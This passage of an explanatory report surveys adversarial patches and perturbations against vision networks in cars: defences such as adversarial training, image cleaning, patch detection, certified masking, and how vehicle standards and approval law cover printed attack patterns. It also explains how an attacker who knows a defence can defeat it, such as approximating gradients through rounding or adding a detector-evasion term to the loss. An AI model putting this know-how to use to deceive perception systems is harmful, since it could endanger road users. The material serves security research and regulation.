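The inner search looks for the perturbation *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that most raises the loss *L* for an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The outer search adjusts the weights *θ* of the network *f* to lower the average loss on these worst cases across the training images.

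Adversarial training uses a few steps of projected gradient descent to search for perturbations that mislead the network, then trains on whatever it finds. A low loss would guarantee robustness, at least on the training images, if the search could find the worst perturbation, but for a large network it can't. A longer or better search may later find a perturbation that the training missed.

The inner search takes far longer for patches. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, needed about three and a half hours on a fast graphics card to compute a single patch. That is too slow to repeat at every training step, so the team computed a few patches in advance and pasted them into the training photographs. This exposes the detector to only a handful of patches during training, which leaves open how well it handles others.

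The team, from Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, computed a patch that hid people from an ordinary YOLOv10 detector, then retrained the detector with that patch pasted onto a quarter of the people. They computed a second-order patch on the retrained detector, retrained again, and repeated the process until they had five hardened detectors. For the tests, they used new patches computed in the same way but not used in training.

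Scores are average precision for people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary detector scored 0.59 on unaltered photographs and 0.52 with plain grey squares on half of the people. Hardening barely affected accuracy on unaltered photographs, where the retrained detectors scored 0.58 or 0.59. It helped little when each detector trained only on the latest patch. The computed patches then lowered the score by 0.10 more than the grey squares did, averaged over all pairings of patch and detector, and by 0.16 more in the worst pairing.

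Training on three new patches per round worked better, but detectors trained only on the newest generation of patches lost some of their resistance to the previous one. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this problem. Even then, the scores only partly returned to the level measured with grey squares, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

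Hardening may also help the attacker. When the detectors trained only on the latest patches, second-order patches did more damage than first-order ones to 21 other, unhardened YOLO detectors. An attacker could therefore harden a public detector and then compute a patch against it.

The experiment may understate how well adversarial training can work, because the detectors were trained on larger patches than those in the main test. The training patches were 75 to 90 percent as wide as the shorter side of a person's bounding box, while the test patches were 50 percent as wide. All the patches were digital, and the only objects were people.

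### Cleaning the picture

Engineers can alter each camera image before the network receives it, leaving the network itself unchanged. Median blurring replaces every pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes fine speckle and keeps edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values, so very small changes disappear. Randomization resizes the image slightly, shifts it or adds noise, in the hope that a finely tuned pattern will stop working. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures, can redraw the image without the pattern.

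Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared these methods with adversarial training. They tested the network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source Level 2 system. They altered that vehicle's pixels in recorded driving videos. The strongest attack was Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The table shows the average error it caused, in metres. A positive number means that the network overestimated the distance.

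| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Randomization | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |

With blurring or rounding, the average error was still more than 25 metres for vehicles within 20 metres, where errors are most dangerous. Randomization helped a great deal at that range, but it made distant vehicles seem 21 metres too close on average, which could cause needless braking. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so the average of −0.20 between 20 and 40 metres doesn't prove that the estimates in that range were accurate.

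The diffusion model did well at close range but took 1 to 2 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. The simpler cleaning methods took about 20 milliseconds, and adversarial training adds no delay on the road because the work is done beforehand. Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most practical of the methods they tried. They also warn that it can harm estimates at long range, because the network trained on mixed attacks made an average error of −43 metres beyond 60 metres. That error occurred only under random noise, the weakest of their attacks, while errors under the three computed attacks stayed below 1.5 metres at the same range. The −43 metre figure therefore looks more like an outlier or a misprint than a general effect of the training.

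Adversarial training against only one attack can make a detector more vulnerable to others. The team also tested YOLOv8 on stop signs. Without adversarial training, the detector had a mean average precision of 72.7 out of 100 under the fast gradient sign method. After training on stop signs altered with RP₂, the sticker attack, it scored only 40.8. Training on a mixture of attacks raised the score to 88.6. The same mixture lowered the scores under Auto-PGD and RP₂ by about 7 points each, although the detector then found a larger share of the signs.

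One result casts doubt on the stop-sign figures. Random noise lowered the ordinary detector's score to 70.5, but Auto-PGD lowered it only to 95.1. Auto-PGD uses the network's weights to search for a damaging pattern, so it should do more damage than noise unless the noise is much stronger. The team suggests that Auto-PGD has little effect when a detector has only one class to recognise, but poor settings could also be the reason. In either case, resisting Auto-PGD is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack barely affected the ordinary detector.

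### Finding the patch

Blurring a whole image to remove one patch is crude, so several defences try to find and remove only the patch. *Signals Are All You Need* (Bunzel, Frick and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a method that uses classical signal processing to find it. One analyses compression errors, which tend to differ where something has been inserted into a picture. The other measures texture. The software then outlines the suspicious region and fills it in. On images with real-world patches, the two versions reached accuracies of 80 and 81 percent.

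Bunzel and Gelbing (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Robustness against Occlusion*, found that covering a patch neutralises it once the software has located it, so filling in the region may not be necessary. Covering the patch takes less computation than repainting the area with a diffusion model, and it leads to fewer false detections because such a model sometimes paints in objects that weren't there.

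An accuracy of 80 percent doesn't distinguish missed patches from false alarms. False alarms matter a lot for a car because nearly every frame it records contains no patch. If the software wrongly detected a patch in only 1 percent of frames, a camera recording 20 frames a second would produce a false alarm about every five seconds. Each time, the software would cover a part of the scene that might contain a pedestrian.

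Many patch finders also rely on patches being conspicuous. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, computed patches that aren't. Their program, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, first chooses where in a photograph to put the patch. For each possible position it calculates

*G* = Σ *J* / *S*

where the sum runs over the pixels the patch would cover. *J* measures how much a pixel contributes to the correct label, and *S* how easily a person would notice a change there. A high *G* therefore marks an area that matters to the network and has enough texture to hide a change. The program then adjusts the pixels, scaling the red, green and blue values of each by the same factor, so that its brightness changes but its basic colour doesn't. A term in the loss penalises changes where they would show.

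Dutta and Zhang tried to make the classifier ResNet-50 label photographs as "toaster" and passed them through six defences against patches. For comparison, they used the colourful patch of Brown and colleagues and a patch whose pixels could change by at most 16 steps out of 255. These are the success rates in percent:

| Defence | Colourful patch | Patch limited to 16 steps | IAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
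| Jedi | 46.8 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 11.6 | 100 |
| DW | 1.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

The middle column is more worrying because five of the six defences mostly failed against patches that people could easily spot. These patches were made by limiting the change, without any of IAP's refinements. In a test with 28 people, participants picked them out 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for IAP's patches.

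For a car, IAP is less of a threat than the table suggests. Each patch covered 14 percent of the picture, and the program fitted it to one photograph, which took about 19 seconds on a larger network. A print that blends into its surroundings from one angle will stand out from another as the car approaches. Dutta and Zhang report an average success rate of 70 percent for printed patches seen from various viewpoints, but the target was again an image classifier. The result is still a problem for patch finders, because a manufacturer can't assume that every patch will be as conspicuous as the ones in the training set.

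### An attacker who knows the defence

Dutta and Zhang computed their patches on the undefended network, without using any knowledge of the defences. An attacker who knows how a defence works can include it in the search. If *g* is the cleaning step and *f* the network, the program searches for a pattern that misleads *f*(*g*(*x*)) rather than *f*(*x*), treating the cleaning as another layer of the network.

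Some cleaning steps seem to prevent this. Rounding is one, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and the search stops, which can look like robustness in a test. But the attacker can compute the output with rounding and then treat the rounding as if it weren't there when working backwards. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong and usually good enough. Against randomization, the program can average over many random versions, just as it averages over viewing angles to make a pattern work in print. To evade a patch finder, it can add the finder's confidence to the loss:

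*L* = *L*(wrong output) + *λ* · *L*(patch found)

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker who adapts in this way can undermine defences supported only by test results. The openpilot study doesn't test its defences against such an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe computing their attacks first and then running the altered images through each defence, so the errors in the table show how the defences perform against attackers who don't know about them. A better-informed attacker could cause larger errors. The Karlsruhe experiment did compute new attacks against each hardened detector, and its results were therefore less encouraging.

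A carmaker can make an attack harder by keeping its software secret, and poor transfer probably protected most of the cars in the test with printed signs. But every car sold contains a copy of the software, and if someone extracts it, the manufacturer can't quickly retrain and replace the network. Test results remain valid after such a leak only if the attacker in the test already knew the software.

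### A proof for small changes

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against perturbations. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, lets the network label them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the most common label a probability of *p*₁ and the runner-up a probability of *p*₂, then no perturbation smaller than

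*R* = (*σ* / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Since 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration is small relative to the noise, the clouds largely overlap, so the share of copies with each label can't differ much between them. In the worst case, an alteration of size *R* makes the two leading labels equally common.

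With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, so changing a single value by 0.5 exceeds the radius. A colour patch 30 pixels square has 2,700 values, and changing each by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size √(2,700 × 0.25), or about 26, which is about 80 times the radius.

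More noise would enlarge the radius, but reaching 26 with the same probabilities would take a standard deviation of about 20, and no network could recognise anything in such a picture. The guarantee also covers only very small changes when they are spread over the whole image. A perturbation of size 0.32 spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square changes each value by about a fifth of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, while attackers in many studies may change each value by up to 8 steps. The software can also only estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

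### Covering a patch without finding it

An attacker can change the pixels inside a patch by any amount, but the patch covers only one area of the image. PatchCleanser, a certified defence for image classifiers by Xiang and colleagues, relies on this limit. It covers one part of the image after another with a blank mask, on the reasoning that one of the masks must hide the whole patch, wherever it is.

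To choose the masks, engineers have to assume a maximum patch size. For an image *n* pixels wide, an assumed patch width *p* and *k* mask positions per side, the masks are *s* pixels apart and *m* pixels wide:

*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*⌉ and *m* = *p* + *s* − 1

The symbol ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2 percent of the area. Six positions per side give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, placed at 33-pixel intervals. Neighbouring masks overlap just enough that any patch of the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one mask.

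The software first labels all 36 masked images. If all the labels match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and applies each of the 36 masks to it as a second mask. If all the resulting images keep the differing label, the software returns that label. If no differing label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the picture shows a stop sign, and a patch makes the network label it as a speed limit. If the network would recognise the sign under any pair of masks without the patch, the software still returns "stop sign", whatever the patch looks like. The 36 labels can't all be "speed limit", because one mask hides the patch. A dissenting mask with a wrong label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back "stop sign". If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the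 patch is a dissenter, and the network labels all its doubly masked images "stop sign", so the software returns that label.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, a thousand-class photo collection, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for the undefended network. For 62.1 percent of the images, the proof rules out any successful attack with a single square patch covering up to 2 percent of the area. That share fell to 46.1 percent for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5 percent for patches half as wide as the image. IAP's patches were 84 pixels wide and nearly invisible, but invisibility wouldn't help them against PatchCleanser, because its masks cover every part of the image in turn.

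These shares were measured on a test collection. To certify an image, the program must compare its prediction under every pair of masks with the correct label. That label isn't available on the road, so a car's software can't determine whether the guarantee applies to the image it is processing.

The assumed patch size is a bigger problem for a moving car than for a photo collection. A poster that fills 2 percent of the image at 20 metres fills 8 percent at 10 metres and 32 percent at 5, so a guarantee for 2 percent would lapse as the car gets close. Engineers can assume a larger patch, but then the masks grow and hide more of the object. The certified share also depends on the number of patches. In a sample of 500 images, it was 63.2 percent for one patch covering 2 percent of the image and 45.8 percent for two patches covering 1 percent each.

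Checking so many masked images also takes time. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser needed 672 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres in that time. With fewer masks it needed 79 milliseconds, but the certified share dropped to 44.3 percent. Several graphics cards in parallel would shorten the delay. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the approach to images with several labels, still calls PatchCleanser the best certified patch defence for images with one label.

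### The same idea for detectors

A car needs boxes around objects, and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted the masking to detectors. The software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, once with each side blanked out, which makes 120 masked images. Some of these images hide the patch completely wherever it lies, as long as it doesn't stretch across the whole picture. Engineers need to assume a patch size only to calculate the guarantee, not to run the defence.

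The detector often finds the same object many times, sometimes only its left or lower half. To remove duplicates, the software deletes any box from a masked image that has more than 60 percent of its area inside a single box from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one box. If a patch has hidden a motorcycle in the full image, no full-image box covers the partial boxes from the masked images, so the software keeps them and includes the motorcycle in its final list of objects.

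An attacker might try to exploit the deletion step by creating a false box that covers the correct ones, but the proof accounts for this. Suppose a masked image without the patch yields a box that covers 70 percent of a pedestrian and nothing else. To delete that box, a false box would have to contain more than 60 percent of it. The false box would then cover more than 42 percent of the pedestrian, so the list would still include a box marking her location.

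The table shows the percentage of objects that no single square patch covering 1 percent of the image can hide. The last column is for patches that overlap the object. "Far away" means more than a tenth of the image's height and width from the object.

| Photo collection and detector | Patch far away | Patch close by | Patch on the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
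| VOC, Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |

Even without a patch, the detectors found only 80 percent of the objects in VOC and 60 percent of those in COCO at the settings used. The defence lowers average precision by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. However, a pedestrian with a patch on her coat falls in the last column, where the guarantee covers fewer than a quarter of the objects. The team also counted an object as protected if the final box was guaranteed to touch any part of it. A box around one arm may be enough to make a car brake, but it gives a poor estimate of where the person is going.

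With eight graphics cards and further optimisation, the software could process 25 images a second. Xiang and colleagues also report better certified results than the previous method on KITTI, a collection of street recordings, so the approach isn't limited to everyday photographs.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects. The method adds boxes from 120 partial views, and most of those views may still contain the patch, so a pattern designed to create a false vehicle has many extra chances to succeed. This is a serious gap for a car, because needless braking is the easier error to cause. Engineers could require several partial views to agree before accepting a box, but the proof depends on a single good view being enough.

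### Checks outside the network

A car can check the camera's output against lidar or radar, earlier frames, and a map. These checks need no access to the network's internals, and conventional software can run them quickly.

A check over time relies on the pattern causing errors that flicker or jump. At 20 frames a second, if the estimated distance to an obstacle drops from 20 metres to 12 between two frames, the gap would have to be closing at 576 km/h, so the software can reject the new value. But there has to be a limit on how long it keeps rejecting, because a vehicle that suddenly cuts in also causes a jump. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay uses up 7 metres of the distance available for braking.

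A slow or steady error passes this test. The Bochum infrared attack worked in most frames of a drive past the sign, and ControlLoc's false movement followed the tracker's own rules about how far an object may shift. For a steady error in distance, software can use the rate at which an object grows in the image:

growth per second = closing speed / distance

At 50 km/h, a stationary car 20 metres ahead grows in the camera image by 69 percent a second. If a scratched lens cover makes it seem 27.2 metres away, the expected growth is only 51 percent. The software can detect this mismatch in principle, but for an object 100 pixels wide the difference is about one pixel per frame, so it has to measure over several frames. The check also assumes that the pattern has not shifted the edges of the box around the car and that the software has the correct closing speed. If the other car is moving, the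 software may estimate its speed from the same distorted distances.

A map can show a stop sign that a patch has hidden from the camera, or expose a fake one. This assumes that the map is up to date and that the car knows its position from a source the pattern hasn't disturbed. Roadworks are a problem because their signs are real but missing from the map, so software that relies too heavily on the map would ignore them. If the software instead follows the stricter of the two whenever map and camera disagree, the car will still stop at a hidden stop sign, but it will also stop at a fake one.

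A map also records only fixed features. It can show that a junction has a traffic light, but not whether the light is red or whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

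## What approval law and technical standards require

Vehicle engineers distinguish safety, which covers unintended harm, from security, which covers deliberate attacks. A broken sensor or software that performs badly in fog is a safety problem. Each field has its own standards and often its own department within a company.

A printed pattern can be seen as either a safety problem or a security problem. In the Karlsruhe test, a poster under a traffic light sometimes made a research car drive on towards a red light. Nobody had broken into the car's software, so a security engineer might blame an inadequate detector and consider it a safety problem. But someone had computed the poster to cause this error, so a safety engineer might consider it an attack and leave it to the security department. If both reason this way, nobody in the company deals with the problem.

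### Three standards and one poster

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 (2018 edition) covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard, such as a car running a red light, by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how well people could still prevent it. Higher ratings bring stricter requirements for avoiding and handling faults.

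The poster would get the same rating as a loose cable, because the rating depends on the hazard and not on its cause. But the poster involves no fault, since the camera works and the processor carries out the network's calculations correctly. Reading red as green is arguably still a malfunction, because the designers intended something else, but typical measures against faults would do little about it. With duplicate hardware, for example, two identical networks would misread the light in the same way.

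ISO 21448 (2022) covers systems that work as built but still aren't good enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, circumstances in a scene that expose a weakness, such as low sun behind a traffic light. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. The poster acts just like a triggering condition, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers the poster only if the poster doesn't count as one.

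The striped disc that the Freiburg researchers drew by hand illustrates how awkward the boundary between a triggering condition and a security matter is. Similar stripes on a shop awning are a triggering condition if they disturb a motion network, but they may be a security matter if someone hangs them up to cause a crash. The network makes the same error and needs the same repair in both cases.

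ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what needs protection, describe how someone could compromise it, and rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack. They often rate feasibility by the time, expertise and equipment the attack requires, and by the attacker's opportunity and knowledge of the system.

For the poster, most of these factors favour the attacker. The Tübingen patch took a few hours to compute, and anyone can stand beside a public road. The main obstacle is getting knowledge of the system, since most patches computed on public networks failed on the four commercially available cars. An engineer who assumes the network's weights stay secret will therefore rate the attack much less feasible than one who assumes somebody extracts them.

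The standard's basic concepts fit this attack less well. Cybersecurity usually means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and the poster leaves the camera image intact. Engineers can make the concepts fit by treating the list of detected objects as the information whose integrity needs protection. The standard allows this, but an engineer who starts from data connections and access rights may not think of it.

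ISO 21448 thus offers the better methods for finding and reducing the weakness, while ISO/SAE 21434 is better for judging whether someone would exploit it. A manufacturer needs both, and ideally one person responsible for the overlap. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases, supplement them. None of these standards is a law. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, mentions the first three only in a footnote, as examples of what an authority's experts should know.

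### The legal texts and their status

In Europe, a manufacturer can't sell a new model until an authority has granted type approval, the official decision that a vehicle type meets the legal requirements. Several texts could apply to the poster, and they had the following status in December 2026:

| Text | Subject | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity of vehicles | In force |
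| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving from Level 3 upwards | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| German law on autonomous driving and its approval ordinance | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | In force since July 2021 and July 2022 |
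| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | In force since August 2024, applying in stages |

### Regulation 155 and its annex of threats

The current version of Regulation 155 includes a third supplement, in force since 10 January 2025. Under the regulation, a manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, confirming that it has a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. It must then show for each vehicle type that it has assessed the risks, taken suitable measures and tested them.

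The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". It defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, which includes the poster. But it does not define "cyber". A manufacturer's lawyer could argue that a cyber threat has to reach the car as data or through its electronics. An opponent could reply that the poster does act on electronics, because the camera records it and a processor then gives the wrong result.

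An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider. This is how the attacks described so far compare with it:

| Attack | Closest entry in the annex | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware that alters camera images | Introduction of malicious software | Express |
| Foil or scratched cover on the camera | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Good |
| Infrared light on a traffic sign | Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Doubtful |
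| Sign with written commands | Accepting information from an untrusted source | Poor |
| Printed patch or poster | None | None |

The second entry fits well because the annex gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, much as the foil disturbs a camera. The infrared case is doubtful because the entry belongs to a group about a vehicle's connectivity, and "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems. The entry on untrusted sources belongs to a group about communication channels. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that collects vehicle regulation documents, records an amendment that improved the explanations of spoofing, or faked messages. In the current text, the faked messages are radio messages, such as those from other vehicles or navigation satellites.

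The protective measures in the annex also fit these attacks poorly. For manipulated sensors, the annex requires measures against unauthorised access, but an attacker can hang a poster beside a road without access to the vehicle. For information from untrusted sources, it requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic, but a traffic light has no digital signature to check. The most useful suggestion is to compare data from different sources, which the annex lists for falsified vehicle data. Checking a camera against a map or lidar is one such comparison.

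The manufacturer's duties extend beyond the annex, though. UNECE's text requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk". If a listed measure is unsuitable or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) reports that a workshop of the participating countries warned against using the annex as a checklist. An assessment of a camera-based driving system could hardly be exhaustive if it left out computed visual patterns, since researchers have been publishing such attacks for years.

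This is still an inference and has weaker consequences than an express duty. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a listed threat. For printed patterns, it must first decide that the risk is relevant. The authority must also test whether the manufacturer has put its protective measures in place, but it checks only a sample and focuses on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rates as high. If the manufacturer rates printed patterns as a low risk, nobody may ever test them. The regulation requires only "proportionate" measures and sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate.

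Authorities could reach different conclusions about whether printed patterns are relevant. Before an authority grants its first approval, it has to share its methods and criteria with the others in a database, and they have 14 days to comment. If the authorities can't agree, a UN working party has to settle on a common interpretation. An authority that considers printed patterns relevant could use this procedure to raise the matter.

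After the sale, the manufacturer still has to watch for new threats, check that its measures work and report to the authority at least once a year. It also has to provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. If a printed pattern counts as an attack, this data would have to include camera images. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked what happens to such duties if a manufacturer goes out of business while its cars are still on the road.

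In the same collection of documents, the United Kingdom argued that Regulation 155 covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but not from its customers, the companies that operate driverless fleets. It proposed additions to the annex to cover risks from these companies. A country could propose an entry for manipulated surroundings in the same way, which would make explicit a duty that is now only inferred.

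### Lane keeping under Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Cyber-attacks must not impair it, and the manufacturer proves this by complying with Regulation 155. This requirement therefore raises the same question about what counts as a cyber-attack.

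The rule on collisions could also apply to these patterns, because it has no exception for deliberate causes. A collision caused by a pattern is arguably foreseeable once researchers have published the attack. A manufacturer could reply that the possibility of an attack doesn't make a particular collision foreseeable, especially when nobody knows how often such attacks happen. It could add that the roads in question have few traffic lights or pedestrians. But patterns could still appear there on the road surface or on other vehicles, and a driver who is looking away won't notice the error.

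### The new regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first worldwide regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a notification dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries that take part in the agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the UN regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, so no manufacturer could hold an approval under it in December 2026. The regulation's number, 185, is still in brackets in the notification, although working groups already use it.

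The forum has a second text, Global Technical Regulation 26, with matching technical requirements. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that the UN regulation is binding in the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. It describes the global technical regulation as a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, in which each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

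Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts depend more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in traffic than on strict pass/fail tests. An authority therefore can't simply look up whether a car has passed a test with printed patterns.

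According to an Inside Global Tech article, the draft mainly requires the system to obey traffic law, avoid collisions with relevant objects and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The authority also checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The article mentions cybersecurity in general terms but lists no separate duty concerning manipulated surroundings.

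A competent human driver would see a red light above an odd poster and stop, so it seems that a self-driving car should too. By this standard, a manufacturer would have to do more about adversarial patterns than about convincing forgeries such as the fake 80 sign.

Whether a car that a poster can deceive passes a comparison with a human driver depends on whether the comparison applies to each situation or to driving as a whole. A manufacturer could argue that its car causes far fewer crashes than people do, even if a rare poster deceives it. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows this argument, because it describes the human driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers explain how they apply it. Under the guidance, no single approach counts as better than the others. But an average over ordinary traffic includes few or no attacks,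 so it provides little evidence about what happens when someone puts up a poster.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026 and needed restructuring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Another proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would broaden the cybersecurity problems a manufacturer has to report from compromised control units to any threat identified to a control unit that matters for safety. This would make it easier to include a printed pattern, which compromises no control unit, but the wording still centres on the car's electronics.

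Further changes are under discussion. A Japanese paper on end-to-end systems, among the October 2026 documents on GlobalAutoRegs, lists concerns about limited insight into their decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident. It proposes discussing whether such systems need their own rules. The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would regulate how companies develop and monitor their models, without test procedures for particular products. Such a system could require a company to have a process for dealing with adversarial patterns, but it wouldn't give authorities a standard for how well a network has to resist them.

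### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already allows type approval for driverless vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, journeys on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Manufacturers must provide documents showing that the system is, in the words of a recital, "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Again, one can only infer whether a scene with a printed pattern counts as a relevant scenario.

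*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. Until then, the EU scheme had allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. The amendment prepares the way for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking and adds detailed requirements for this function, including a top speed of 30 km/h.

One of these requirements comes closer to covering printed patterns than most other vehicle rules. If a parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle, that information must be kept secure while the system is operating. The amended definition of valet parking gives localisation markers as an example of external infrastructure. These markers help a car work out where it is, and can be patterns printed on a garage wall. If someone alters a marker so that the car misjudges its position, the rule plausibly applies.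 It doesn't apply to a patch on a pillar that stops the car from detecting a pedestrian, because the car doesn't rely on the patch for information.

The parking system is subject to a stricter rule. It must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, with no exception for deliberate deception. The tests place the smallest object the system must detect in several positions, such as behind a curve and on a ramp, but don't include an object with an adversarial pattern. The authority sets the pass marks and may require additional conditions, so it could add such a test without a change in the law.

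### German approval law

Germany had rules for autonomous vehicles before the EU did. Its 2021 law, part of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can perform the driving task independently without a person driving (quoted in Kirchmair 2021, *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?*). The law limits such vehicles to defined operating areas. A technical supervisor, who need not be in the vehicle, must be able to switch off the driving function and approve certain manoeuvres.

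Germany's approval ordinance (AFGBV) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit for the vehicle. The authority responsible under state law then approves the area where the vehicle will drive, and finally the owner registers the vehicle. The federal cybersecurity office (BSI) contributes expertise on IT security but doesn't grant the permit.

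The law expressly requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle's electronic and electrical architecture is secure against attacks. The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment and protect critical elements against the dangers it finds. If it discovers manipulation of the vehicle or its electronics, it must inform the authorities immediately. All of this wording concerns the vehicle, so a foil on the camera counts as manipulation, but a poster on a traffic-light pole doesn't. The duty to consider posters has to come from the risk assessment or from the general requirement that the vehicle obey traffic rules by itself.

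The technical supervisor is little help against a pattern, because the vehicle's software doesn't detect the error or report it. Approving each area separately may be more useful. Since the Karlsruhe attack worked only with a single traffic light, an authority could look for junctions where a lane has only one. The law doesn't explicitly require that check.

### The AI Act names the problem but doesn't apply directly

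Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal text on adversarial patterns. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, security measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples. This description fits a printed poster as well as an altered image file, so it includes attacks made without access to the software.

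Article 2(2) exempts most cars from this duty. The Act's first annex divides product laws into two lists. High-risk systems in products covered by Section A, such as toys and lifts, have to meet the Act's requirements directly. Vehicle type approval is in Section B, where only a few articles apply, and Article 15 isn't one of them. The EU's lawmakers chose this arrangement so that vehicles would keep a single approval procedure.

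The AI Act affects vehicle law indirectly. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain technical rules for vehicles that concern AI safety components, including Regulation 2022/1426. The Commission could therefore add a duty to test against adversarial patterns, and would already have a definition to use. However, it does not have to adopt the Act's requirements as they stand and can decide on the details.

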